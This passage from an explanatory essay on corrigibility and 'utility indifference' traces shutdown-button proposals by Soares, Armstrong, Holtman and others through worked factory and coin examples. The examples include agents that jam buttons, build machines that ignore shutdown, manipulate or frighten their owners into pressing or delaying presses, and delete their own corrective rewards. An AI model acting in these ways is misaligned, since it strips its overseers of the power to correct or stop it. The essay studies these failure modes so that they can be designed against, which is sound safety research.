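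Soares and colleagues therefore let the reward vary with the agent's first action. They defined U as

U_N, if nobody presses the button;

U_S + f(a1), if somebody presses it.

They chose the *compensation term* f(a1) to make the agent expect the same utility in both cases. Write E[U_N | No Press; a1] for the normal utility the agent expects if it does a1 and nobody presses the button, and E[U_S | Press; a1] for the shutdown utility it expects if it does a1 and somebody does. Then

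E[U_N | No Press; a1] = E[U_S | Press; a1] + f(a1),

and so

f(a1) = E[U_N | No Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1].

The first part compensates the agent for what it loses when someone shuts it down, which removes its reason to prevent the shutdown. To remove its reason to cause a shutdown, the second part takes away what the agent expects to gain from one.

The agent's second action after a press can be worked out before calculating f. Since f depends only on the first action, it adds the same amount to every possible second action, and the agent chooses whichever is best according to U_S alone. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the shutdown utility the agent expects depends on what it will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f.

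The agent's expected utility for a first action is

E[U; a1] = P(No Press; a1) × E[U_N | No Press; a1] + P(Press; a1) × (E[U_S | Press; a1] + f(a1)).

By the choice of f, the bracket equals E[U_N | No Press; a1]. The two probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

E[U; a1] = E[U_N | No Press; a1].

Suppose a proper shutdown of the factory has a shutdown utility of 5. Act B leaves a line running after the agent stops, so its shutdown utility is only 2.

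| First action | Chance of a press | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if somebody presses | Compensation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Act A, and alarm the owners | 0.6 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Act A, and jam the button | 0 | 9 | none | none | 9 |
| Act B | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The agent does act A and leaves the button and its owners alone. It would do the same if alarming the owners made a press almost certain. But if its action made a press certain, E[U_N | No Press; a1] would be undefined because of the same division by zero that Armstrong faced. His blocked signal prevents this by always giving shutdown some chance of failing.

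### What the agent will pay for

The compensation term fully meets the first of the five conditions. An agent that observes that the shutdown button has been pressed chooses its second action exactly as an agent with the utility function U_S would, so it shuts down.

It also removes the kind of interference that made the fixed reward fail. The agent won't give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press. This holds when the value of the run changes, because f changes with it.

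The agent may still interfere with the button if doing so benefits it in some other way. Armstrong pointed out in 2015 that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials. If the wiring contained copper worth a hundredth of a unit, the factory agent would take it. Armstrong therefore thought indifference had to be combined with other safety measures. The agent can also gain by linking the press to another uncertain event, such as a coin toss, which violates the second and third conditions.

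The same kind of payment can make an agent accept a new goal. In Armstrong's 2015 version, an agent that maximises u receives a signal to maximise v instead, and a random event on the wire has a tiny chance of blocking the signal permanently. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the wire blocks the change),

plus a constant from any earlier changes. Suppose the owners switch the factory agent from making units to saving electricity. It would have expected 10 units under the old goal, and it expects savings worth 3 under the new one. Its utility becomes its actual savings, minus 3, plus 10. It expects a total of 10 whether or not the change goes through, so it has no reason to resist or invite the change. Afterwards, it gains 1 for every extra 1 it saves, so it works properly towards the new goal.

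Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, called these compensatory rewards *corrective rewards*. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. The robot loses a point if one of the rare human checks finds that it gave or refused a wristband wrongly, and it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the customers are adults, and appearance correctly shows whether a customer is an adult in two thirds of cases. The robot expects about 0.50 points per customer if it judges by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone one. A corrective reward given when the robot moves from the door to the bar cancels whatever it expects to gain there, so only the penalties affect its choice at the door. It expects to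 lose 1/300 of a point per customer if it judges by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance.

### Machines that ignore the button

The compensation term fails the fourth condition. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that must write the software for its heavy machinery before starting a construction project. It could include code that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, but writing that code would take a little extra time.

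Suppose the factory agent faces this choice during act A, and the extra work lowers its normal utility by 0.01. If the machines respond to the button, the shutdown utility U_S is still 5. If they don't, they will keep running after a press, nobody will be able to stop them, and U_S will be −1,000,000.

| Software | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
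|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines respond | 9.99 | 5 | 4.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines don't respond | 10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 10 |

The agent builds machines that ignore the button. Without the compensation term, and with a 0.2 chance of a press, it would value machines that respond to the button at about 9 and machines that ignore it at about −200,000. With the term, it would still build machines that ignore the button even if the chance of a press were 0.99. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss in shutdown utility.

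The cause is the minus sign in front of E[U_S | Press; a1]. It stops the agent from gaining from a press, but it also fully compensates the agent for making shutdown worse. The *Pedagogical Guide* compares this to a casino game in which you divide $100 between a red box and a blue one. A coin toss decides which box you get, but first the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red. You therefore have no reason to put anything in the blue box. Likewise, the agent has no reason to use resources to make shutdown go well.

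Once someone has pressed the button, the agent cares about U_S and will try to stop the machines. But it may be unable to, because it wrote software that ignores shutdown commands.

Soares and colleagues saw a conflict between their fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that maximises U_N until someone presses the button must take the extra 0.01. If it should sometimes give up normal utility to keep its machines responsive, the designer has to decide how much. They warned against making responsive machines an absolute requirement, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Subtracting a penalty from U_N for each unresponsive machine would have the same weakness as penalties for blocking the button, since the agent would look for loopholes.

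They also wrote that Armstrong's version, which compares a successful shutdown signal with a blocked one, avoids the problem. Armstrong's own 2015 paper makes this doubtful. It lists an agent creating subagents that can't change their values as a remaining difficulty, and suggests only that a small adjustment might fix it. It also proves that the agent acts purely to maximise u until the change of goal. Unless u itself gives some value to responsive machines, such an agent has no reason to spend resources on them. Armstrong accepted that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and wrote that indifference requires this.

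An agent that can rewrite its own program may neglect its shutdown code in the same way. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a dilemma for the designer when the agent makes a series of decisions. If the agent recalculates the compensation at each step, it may disapprove of the different compensation its future self will use. If its utility function already accounts for these future changes, it expects full compensation for the damage that losing its shutdown code would do, so it won't give up anything to keep the code.

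In 2010, Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep its indifference unless it had some special reason not to, though he warned that this was not guaranteed. Applying his correction a second time changes nothing, since the averages are already equal. But Armstrong and O'Rourke later noted that an agent would expect no gain or loss from deleting its corrective reward. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full value the agent expects from its new goal. This would give the agent a small reason to keep the corrective reward, but it would no longer be exactly indifferent.

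### Probabilities inside the utility function

The compensation term depends on what the agent expects to happen after each action, so calculating it requires probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on using the agent's own probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong.

Suppose act A yields 10 units of utility if the raw material is good and 5 if it is bad. The agent puts the chance that the material is good at 0.8, so it expects 9 units if nobody presses the button. Its owners, who know more about their supplier, put the chance at 0.6 and expect 8. If they use their own figure, they will set the total value of a shutdown at 8, and the agent will think No Press is worth 1 more than Press. With a 0.2 chance of a press, it would give up as much as 0.2 units to prevent one. If the owners use the agent's figure instead, a shutdown is worth 9 and the agent has no reason to resist,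 even though its forecast is worse than theirs.

In Savage's theory, the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely anything is. An agent with a compensation term breaks this rule. If its beliefs about the raw material change before it chooses its first action, it assigns a different utility to the same shutdown.

This makes it harder to separate beliefs from utilities by altering the program. If the designer gives a compensated agent a new probability for good material, the compensation changes too. The probability of a press is an exception, because it doesn't appear in f(a1) and has cancelled out of E[U; a1]. If the designer raised the agent's stored probability of a press from 0.2 to 0.9 for every first action and left its other beliefs alone, the agent would still take the same first action.

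## 2014 to 2018: why an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible

In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares, described what can go wrong when an agent with a compensation term has some influence over its shutdown button.

The agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that will press the button unless the ticket wins. It ranks first actions by E[U_N | No Press; a1], the normal utility it expects if the button stays unpressed. With the device in place, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values this plan as highly as a certain win. Fallenstein called the device an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen.

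Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 that, in general, a compensated agent that has not yet observed the button chooses exactly like an agent that maximises normal utility and believes nobody will press it. If nobody does press it, the compensated agent goes on maximising normal utility. The proof uses the cancellation in the previous section, which removes the probability of a press from the agent's expected utility.

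Some of this behaviour follows from the design, since the agent was supposed to maximise normal utility until someone pressed the button. But the lottery device works only because the agent can influence whether the button is pressed. An agent without that influence also behaves strangely, though in a simpler way.

### Disbelief and constant reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat effective disbelief as something a designer might want. They compare two agents betting on a coin. One is certain the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The other isn't certain, but it receives a fixed reward if the coin lands heads, however it bets. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because it can't lose anything if the coin lands heads.

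Their theorem applies to *unriggable* events. An event is unriggable if, after every history of observations and actions, its probability is the same whichever *policy* the agent follows. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after any history. Unriggability extends Savage's requirement that states be act-independent from one choice to a series of choices. The agent may still learn about an unriggable event, as it might learn from a forecast that rain is likely.

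Let Z be an unriggable event with probability below 1, and let R be a reward function. One agent maximises R but treats Z as impossible. A second agent has accurate probabilities, and receives R if Z does not happen and a constant c if it does. The theorem is that the two agents behave the same way.

To prove it, take any policy and consider only the histories in which Z doesn't happen. Multiply the reward for each of these histories by its true probability under the policy, and call the total S. The disbelieving agent ignores all other histories and divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − z so that they add up to 1. It therefore values the policy at

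D = S / (1 − z).

The second agent also counts the constant it receives when Z happens, so it values the policy at

C = cz + S = cz + (1 − z)D.

Since z is the same for every policy, C is D multiplied by a fixed positive number, plus a fixed amount. Both agents therefore rank all policies in the same order.

In the factory, the disbelieving agent values act A at 10 and act B at 6. An agent that gives Press a probability of 0.2 and receives c after any press values the acts at 8 + 0.2c and 4.8 + 0.2c. If c is 5, the values are 9 and 5.8; if c is −1,000, they are −192 and −195.2. Act A is ahead by 3.2 whatever the value of c.

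Armstrong and O'Rourke use the theorem to correct their concert robot, which gave everyone a wristband because a human checks only one customer in a hundred. They set the robot's reward to zero whenever no human checks, so it acts as if a human checked everyone. An adult with a wristband earns the robot a point by buying a drink, and a teenager with one now loses it a point in penalties. Half the customers are adults and half are teenagers, so giving everyone a wristband is worth nothing on average. Judging by appearance is worth a sixth of a point per customer, so the robot does that instead.

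The theorem is also the null-state case of the rescaling result, in which an observer can't distinguish zero probability from constant utility. Decision theorists had treated this as an obstacle to learning an agent's beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who cite none of that literature, used the same algebra to control an agent's behavior.

The designer still has to know that the event is unriggable. The agent's choices may not be enough to establish this, because an agent can satisfy Savage's postulates while believing that it influences the event, as Baccelli showed.

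After a press, a compensated agent follows the shutdown utility U_S, whereas an agent with a constant reward has no reason to shut down because it receives c whatever it does. But if neither agent can influence whether a press occurs, both choose their first action based only on what it yields in No Press.

### A bet against shutdown

Suppose someone offers the factory agent a side bet during act A. It gains 1 unit if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 units if somebody does. An ordinary agent that gives a press a probability of 0.2 values the bet at

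0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −199.2,

so it refuses.

Suppose the agent now has a compensation term and its shutdown utility counts the full loss. A proper shutdown was worth 5, so a shutdown after losing the bet is worth −995.

| | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if somebody presses | Compensation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A without the bet | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
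| Act A with the bet | 11 | −995 | 1,006 | 11 |

The agent accepts the bet, and would do so even if it stood to lose a million units after a press. It wouldn't give up a hundredth of a unit for a bet that paid a million after a press. An observer who compared its bets on Press with roulette tickets, as Anscombe and Aumann proposed, would infer that it assigns Press a probability of zero. Checking its choices against Savage's postulates wouldn't reveal the mistake.

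The distortion can spread to bets that aren't about the button. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its raw material is good. The owners press the button with probability 0.1 if the material is good and 0.6 if it is bad, so the overall chance of a press is still 0.2. If nobody presses, the probability that the material is good is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, and the compensated agent bets as if the probability were 0.9 instead of 0.8.

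The agent is offered a bet in which it gains 1 unit if the material is good and loses 6 if it is bad, whether or not anyone presses the button. By its stored beliefs, the bet is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4. But it acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it values the bet at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 and accepts. People press shutdown buttons when they think something is wrong, so the agent is most likely to discount the faults that would lead them to press the button.

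### Fixed and varying compensation

A designer could avoid these bad bets by adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome in Press. As earlier examples showed, this doesn't change the agent's choices between acts or bets as long as the agent can't influence whether the press happens. In the original factory example, where utility equals the number of units, adding 10 in Press makes act A worth 10 in either state.

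But act B is now worth 6 if nobody presses the button and 16 if somebody does. During act B, the agent would give up as much as 4 units of utility to alarm its owners if that raised the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.6. The fixed amount that makes the agent indifferent to a press during one act gives it a reason to cause one during the other.

Adding a fixed amount to the utility of every outcome in Press is also different from giving every outcome there the same utility. Soares and colleagues use the second method in their simplest model, where they suggest setting the reward for shutdown equal to the highest normal utility available. The table compares both methods with the varying compensation term, assuming the agent originally values units equally in both states.

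| Change to utility in Press | Act A (No Press, Press) | Act B (No Press, Press) | Side bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0 | 6, 6 | Refuses |
| Add 10 to every outcome | 10, 10 | 6, 16 | Refuses |
| Set every outcome to 10 | 10, 10 | 6, 10 | Accepts |
| Add whatever makes the two states equal for each act | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | Accepts |

Only the last method makes the agent indifferent to a press during both acts, but it also makes the agent's bets an unreliable guide to its probabilities. Suppose the designer leaves utility in No Press alone and adjusts utility in Press until the two are equal for every act. Take any two acts that differ only in what they yield after a press. They have the same expected utility in No Press, so after the adjustment they also have the same expected utility in Press, and the agent is indifferent between them. Press is therefore null by Savage's definition,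 whatever formula the designer uses to make the two states equal.

The varying term can also change how strongly the agent prefers one act to another. Without the term, act A is worth 8 and act B is worth 6, a difference of 2. With the term, A is worth 10 and B is still worth 6, so the agent would give up as much as 4 units of utility to do A, because it no longer cares that A produces nothing if someone shuts it down.

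### Pressing the button on bad news

When the agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, it does more than make bad bets. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the probability of heads given No Press is 1. The agent therefore expects 10 from building the arm, and builds it.

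The agent gains because the arm presses the button when the coin lands tails. The compensation then gives the agent the utility it would have expected had the button stayed unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent receives the full value of heads even on tails.

An agent that disbelieved in shutdown would have no reason to build the arm. If it thought the coin was fair but was convinced that something would stop the arm from working, it would expect 5 whether or not it built the arm, so it wouldn't spend anything on one. The compensated agent instead *conditions* on No Press, which means it considers only the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed and increases their probabilities in proportion until they add up to 1. This only produces the bad bets already described, unless the agent can influence the press, in which case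 it can choose which outcomes to remove.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem doesn't apply here, because the arm makes the press riggable. Suppose there is no chance of a press without the arm, and the agent receives a constant c after any press. Watching is worth 5, and building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. The agent builds the arm if c is positive, is indifferent if c is zero, and refuses if c is negative. The constant no longer adds the same amount to every policy, so its value affects the choice.

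The same calculation gives the agent a reason to remove anything that would press the button after good news. If someone has already built an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent expects 0 with the arm and 5 without it, so it would give up as much as 5 units of utility to take the arm apart. Soares and colleagues worry that the programmers might have the same effect as the arm. If they tend to shut the agent down whenever it achieves something that its flawed utility function rates very highly, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

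An agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing damage whenever it gets a bad result, so that its programmers will press the button. In the factory, where act A yields 10 units with good material and 5 with bad, the agent could plan to frighten the owners whenever the material turns out to be bad. If it were sure they would then press the button, it would value act A at the full 10 units.

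Soares and colleagues compared this to evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world, even if the act doesn't cause the good outcome. The philosopher David Lewis criticised this in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". A different way of calculating the compensation might therefore remove the incentive to build the arm. Soares and colleagues expected this problem to be easier to fix than the agent's neglect of its shutdown code.

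Armstrong's original design, in which a random event on the wire occasionally blocks the shutdown signal, avoids the problem with the arm. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the compensation equals what the agent would get if the wire blocked the signal, which is 0 because the coin has already landed tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

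This agent also refuses the side bet against a press. If the wire blocked the signal, the agent would still have lost 1,000 units, so the compensation doesn't cover the loss. But the agent acts as if the wire will block every signal. Suppose the wire blocks only one signal in a million, and a bet pays the agent 1 unit if a signal is blocked but loses it 1,000 if a signal gets through. Since the chance of a press is 0.2, the bet is worth about −200, but the agent values it at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and accepts. It would then want the owners to press the button, because it expects to win the bet only if there is a signal to block.

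Fallenstein imagined such an agent offering a businessperson a bet. The agent promises to make sure that someone presses its button, and bets everything it owns, against ten times as much, that the signal won't get through. The businessperson accepts and almost certainly wins everything the agent owns. Soares and colleagues also concluded that agents of this design still take bad gambles. If the agent could also influence the wire, it could build the lottery device again by arranging for a press and letting the signal through unless its ticket won.

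### Stored, planning and revealed probability

Does the factory agent believe that nobody will press the button? The answer depends on which probability one means:

- The *stored probability* is the figure in the agent's model of the world, which it updates when it receives evidence.
- The *planning probability* is the figure it uses to weight outcomes when it compares actions.
- The *revealed probability* is what an observer infers from its choices, assuming that units are worth the same to it in both states.

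| Agent | Stored | Planning | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Compensated agent that calculates the whole sum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Compensated agent that calculates only E[U_N \| No Press; a1] | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with a false belief that nobody will press | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three agents all take the same first action if they can't influence the press. The two compensated agents share a design but are programmed differently. One multiplies by 0.2 and 0.8, and the figures cancel, while the other takes a shortcut that never uses them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows and uses the true probabilities, so their theorem describes how the agent behaves and does not require it to hold a false belief.

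If someone pressed the button, a compensated agent would recognise the press and follow U_S. An agent that gave a press a probability of zero would have no defined way to update its beliefs, because the usual formula would require it to divide by zero. Compensation avoids this problem, but the agent's first action is still the one it would take if it falsely believed that a press was impossible.

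Rewarding the agent for accurate forecasts with a binarized scoring rule wouldn't reveal the probability of a press that it has stored. A prize that arrives after a press adds nothing to the agent's expected utility, because the compensation cancels it. The agent therefore tries to win the prize only for the case where there is no press, and it does best by reporting that the chance of a press is zero.

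Drèze's method doesn't reveal the agent's probabilities either, though this is an inference from his theory, which he did not apply to shutdown. The method measures what an agent will give up to change the chance of an event, and a compensated agent will give up nothing to change the chance of a press, whatever probabilities it has stored. An agent that thought a press impossible would also give up nothing, and so would one that thought its owners would ignore the report. Tsakas's proxy method fails as well, because it needs bets that the agent still values after a press.

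The way the agent manages the news can reveal some of what it believes about the button. Suppose the arm in the coin example is unreliable, and the agent thinks the arm will press the button only 80% of the time when the coin lands tails. The probability of heads given No Press is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 5/6, so building the arm is worth about 8.33. Since watching is worth 5, the agent will give up as much as 3.33 to build the arm. An observer who already knows the agent's normal utility and its opinion of the coin can calculate the 80% from that maximum.

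The observer learns this only if the agent can arrange its own shutdown, and the payment shows only how closely the agent thinks the press depends on the coin. If there were also a 0.2 chance that the owners would press the button for unrelated reasons, the probability of heads given No Press would stay the same, and so would the payment.

### The 2025 argument about damaged beliefs

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reposts some of the online material written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The material comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein had worked on the problem. In one passage, an imaginary computer scientist keeps proposing ways to make an AI accept a switch from one utility function to another. The reply to one proposal is that it amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can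 ever press the button. The AI would then terrify its user after every setback, since "relative to its injured belief system" doing so would mean that the setbacks couldn't happen.

The argument is the same as in the coin-and-arm case, with a frightened user in place of the arm. The word "injured" is misleading if it refers to the AI's stored beliefs, which may be accurate. The fault is in how the AI uses those beliefs to choose. The passage also omits that the AI gains by frightening its user only if the compensation is based on what the AI expected before the setback.

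A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* illustrated this point with an example. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device works out how long Bob would take to reach each place from where he is and adjusts his reward to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10.

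If traffic has already delayed Bob, the calculation takes the delay into account, so he gains nothing by getting Alice to press the button. The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching between goals, and wondered why MIRI still presented it as open. The same change would remove the reason to build the arm, because an agent that recalculated its compensation after seeing tails would receive 0 after a press instead of 10.

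It would not give Bob any reason to prepare for a press. The commenter accepted that Bob wouldn't spend one extra second on a route that passed close to both places, because the device would compensate him for being far from the cathedral. Bob would also take the side bet against a press if the device covered his losses. The design meets MIRI's objection about setbacks, since Bob has no reason to interfere with Alice, but it doesn't remove effective disbelief, because he still walks as if she will never press the button.

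Another participant, Jan Kulveit, objected to MIRI's setup of the problem. He argued that assuming expected utility and a clean division between beliefs and goals makes the problem very hard to think about, and perhaps impossible to solve. Someone replied in the same discussion that expected utility theory is still the best available account of rational agents, even if it isn't the final one. The compensation term gives Kulveit's objection some support, because it puts the agent's expectations into its utility function and so breaks the division between beliefs and goals that the proposal starts from.

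## 2016 to 2023: attempted repairs and a proof of their limits

To avoid effective disbelief, a designer could put a probability of a press back into the calculation but hold it fixed, so that the agent prepares for a press without trying to make one more or less likely. Arbital's article on utility indifference describes such a rule with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it chooses the act with the highest value of

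0.75 × E[U_N | No Press; act] + 0.25 × E[U_S | Press; act].

The true probability of a press doesn't appear in this sum, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. But the agent now cares what happens after a press. In the software example, machines that respond to the button score 0.75 × 9.99 + 0.25 × 5, or about 8.74, and machines that ignore it score about −250,000. The agent also refuses the side bet against a press, because the bet would lower its score from 8.75 to −240.5.

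The agent's bets on whether the shutdown button will be pressed reveal only the designer's figure. If shutdown utility counts winnings at the same rate as normal utility, the agent bets as if the probability of a press were 0.25, whether its stored probability is 0.2 or 0.9.

The rule fails because the agent can still manage the news. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, which would be terrible according to U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid misses whenever the button stays unpressed, and that case has a weight of 0.75 however rare it is. The agent therefore acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%. With Fallenstein's lottery device, it would act as if its ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

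### Weights that match the real chance of a press

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to make the fixed weight match the true probability of a press. In a simple version of their idea, the agent looks for an act and a probability q such that the act is best when the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at q, and q is the true probability of a press if the agent performs that act.

In the asteroid case, there may be no such pair. If q starts at 0.1, pressing the button only if the asteroid hits seems to cut the chance of an impact to 10%, but the real chance of a press under this plan is 99%. If q is 0.99, the agent does better to press only if the asteroid misses, which seems to cut the chance of an impact to 1%. But the real chance of a press is then 1%, which makes the original plan look best again.

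Olah and Taylor's full proposal replaces conditioning with *intervention*, an idea from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The agent considers what would happen if something outside its control set the button to pressed or unpressed. The asteroid is equally likely to hit in both cases, so committing to press the button achieves nothing. The arm that presses the button on tails is likewise worthless, because setting the button to unpressed leaves the coin fair, and the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

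Intervention also corrects some bets that aren't about the button. In the factory, where the owners press the button more often when the raw material is bad, the compensated agent bet as if the material were good with probability 0.9. An agent that intervenes on the button bets using its stored probability of 0.8.

But the owners' decision to press is evidence about the material, and an agent that cuts this connection can't use that evidence when it prepares for a press. Suppose the agent can set up a quarantine for faulty units, which lowers shutdown utility by 1 but adds 4 if the material is bad. After a real press, the material is bad with probability 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, so the quarantine is worth 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4. An agent that imagines the press as an intervention still puts that probability at 0.2, so it values the quarantine at 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2 and doesn't set it up. Arbital's article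 raises the general worry that such an agent may give the actual world a very low probability, or even zero, because it ignores how the button is correlated with everything else.

### Replacing the press with another event

Armstrong and O'Rourke kept the ordinary rule for expected utility but changed the event on which the agent's reward depends. In their *policy counterfactual*, that event is whether the button would have been pressed if the agent had followed a default policy chosen by the designer. This depends only on how the world started, so nothing the agent does can change it. In the factory, the agent might follow U_S if the owners would have pressed the button during an ordinary run of act A, and U_N otherwise, so it would gain nothing by jamming the button.

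The default policy can be a bad one. For the concert robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke chose a default of checking everybody's identity card, which would earn the robot a reward of −1. The robot never follows this policy and uses it only to define the event "this customer would have a wristband if I always checked". It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

The weakness is that a real press of the button no longer controls the agent. If the factory agent departs from the default act A and alarms its owners, they may press the button when they wouldn't have under A. The agent would keep following U_N. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable when people need actual control.

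Their *causal counterfactual* restores some of that control by using two rare events that the agent can't influence. For example, a device outside the agent's reach could press the factory's button on one day in a hundred, and on another day in a hundred lock it so that nobody can press it. The agent receives its shutdown utility if the device presses the button, its normal utility if the device locks it, and nothing on other days. When the agent observes a press, it can't tell whether the owners or the device did it. It has something to gain only if the device did, so it shuts down. Before any press, it prepares equally for the device pressing the button and for the device locking it.

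This agent acts as if one of the two rare events were certain to happen. It would accept a bet that paid 1 unit on the 2 days in a hundred when the device did something and lost 1,000 units on the other 98. If it learned that the device was idle today, it would have no reason to do anything, including shutting down. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude this case by requiring that the agent can never rule out both events.

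In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a simpler problem. They asked whether an agent that learns from rewards will learn to avoid interruptions if people occasionally interrupt it. According to Arbital's article, the answer depends on the learning rule. An agent that uses *Q-learning* values each situation by the best action available there, as if it would always take that action. Interruptions don't change this value, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. An agent that uses *Sarsa*, another standard rule, learns from the rewards it actually receives, so it may learn to avoid situations where people tend to interrupt it. The designer can correct this by having the agent update its estimates after an interruption as if it had been free to continue.

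The Q-learner's indifference is another case of effective disbelief, since its learning rule doesn't account for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the agent can't modify itself. Their result covers an agent's reasons to avoid an interruption but not its reasons to keep the mechanism that allows interruptions.

### Holtman's car factory

The most complete repair from this period is in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2019), which proves results about an agent design and tests it in a simulated car factory. The agent can make ten cars per time step. Each petrol car adds 2 to its utility before someone presses a "stop petrol cars" button and subtracts 2 afterwards, while each electric car always adds 1. People will press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can give up one car in any step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without correction,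 it lobbies to delay the press.

Holtman's compensation is what an agent pursuing the normal reward would be expected to earn from the moment of the press onward, minus what an agent pursuing the shutdown reward would be expected to earn. An agent compensated this way doesn't lobby. It also has no reason to respond to bad luck by getting the button pressed, because its compensation, like Bob's on the way to Tower Bridge, already allows for the bad luck.

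Holtman simulated the coin-and-arm problem with a gamble that doubles production for one step if the agent wins. If the agent loses, it makes no cars in that step and an arm presses the button. An agent with a version of the compensation term from *Corrigibility* gambled at every probability of winning Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent with the new compensation term gambled when the probability was above 0.5, declined when it was below 0.5, and was indifferent at 0.5.

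The new agent still plans as if the button will not be pressed. In one simulation, it stopped production during step 6 to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars, although the button press at the end of that step meant it would never use the equipment. Holtman points out that the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, so it is not quite accurate to say that the agent believes the button will never be pressed. In the terms used earlier, its stored probability of a press is 1 and its planning probability is 0.

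To make the agent prepare for a press, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward. The penalty applies in any situation from which an agent pursuing the shutdown reward could earn less than 5. In a simulation where a physical process was going to disable electric-car production at step 10, the agent gave up cars to prevent this only when it had the penalty. The penalty also stopped it from building a second petrol-car line that would ignore a stop signal. But the penalty wouldn't stop the agent from building an unstoppable line for petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars.

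Soares and colleagues found a conflict between keeping machines responsive and maximising normal utility. Holtman's penalty resolves it by letting the designer set a minimum standard for shutdown and letting the agent ignore anything above that. Holtman also thought that the negative result of Soares and colleagues came partly from their model, in which nothing can alter an agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent protects it because a successor with a different function would earn less reward under the current one.

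A large enough offer can defeat this protection. Holtman imagined a creature that offers free petrol cars if the agent deletes its compensation. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. An extra penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but Holtman warned that such a penalty would also make the agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely accidents and make it easy to blackmail.

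A stranger failure arises because the compensation subtracts a forecast of what a pure shutdown agent would earn. The agent can lower this forecast by building a detector that sabotages electric-car production whenever the agent's computer is running the shutdown reward alone. The real agent never triggers the detector, because after a press it runs a combined reward function, so the sabotage occurs only in the forecast. The lower forecast raises the compensation, and the agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect it. Holtman removed this incentive by making both forecasts in the compensation with the combined function still in place.

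Holtman's proof that the design works assumes that nothing in the world succeeds in altering the reward function. It also assumes that the agent would lose something by interfering with the button, because the agent is indifferent to interfering when it loses nothing and will take the button apart for even a slight gain. Holtman acknowledged in a revised version of the paper that an agent meeting every condition on the list might still lobby for other reasons.

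### When indifference is enough

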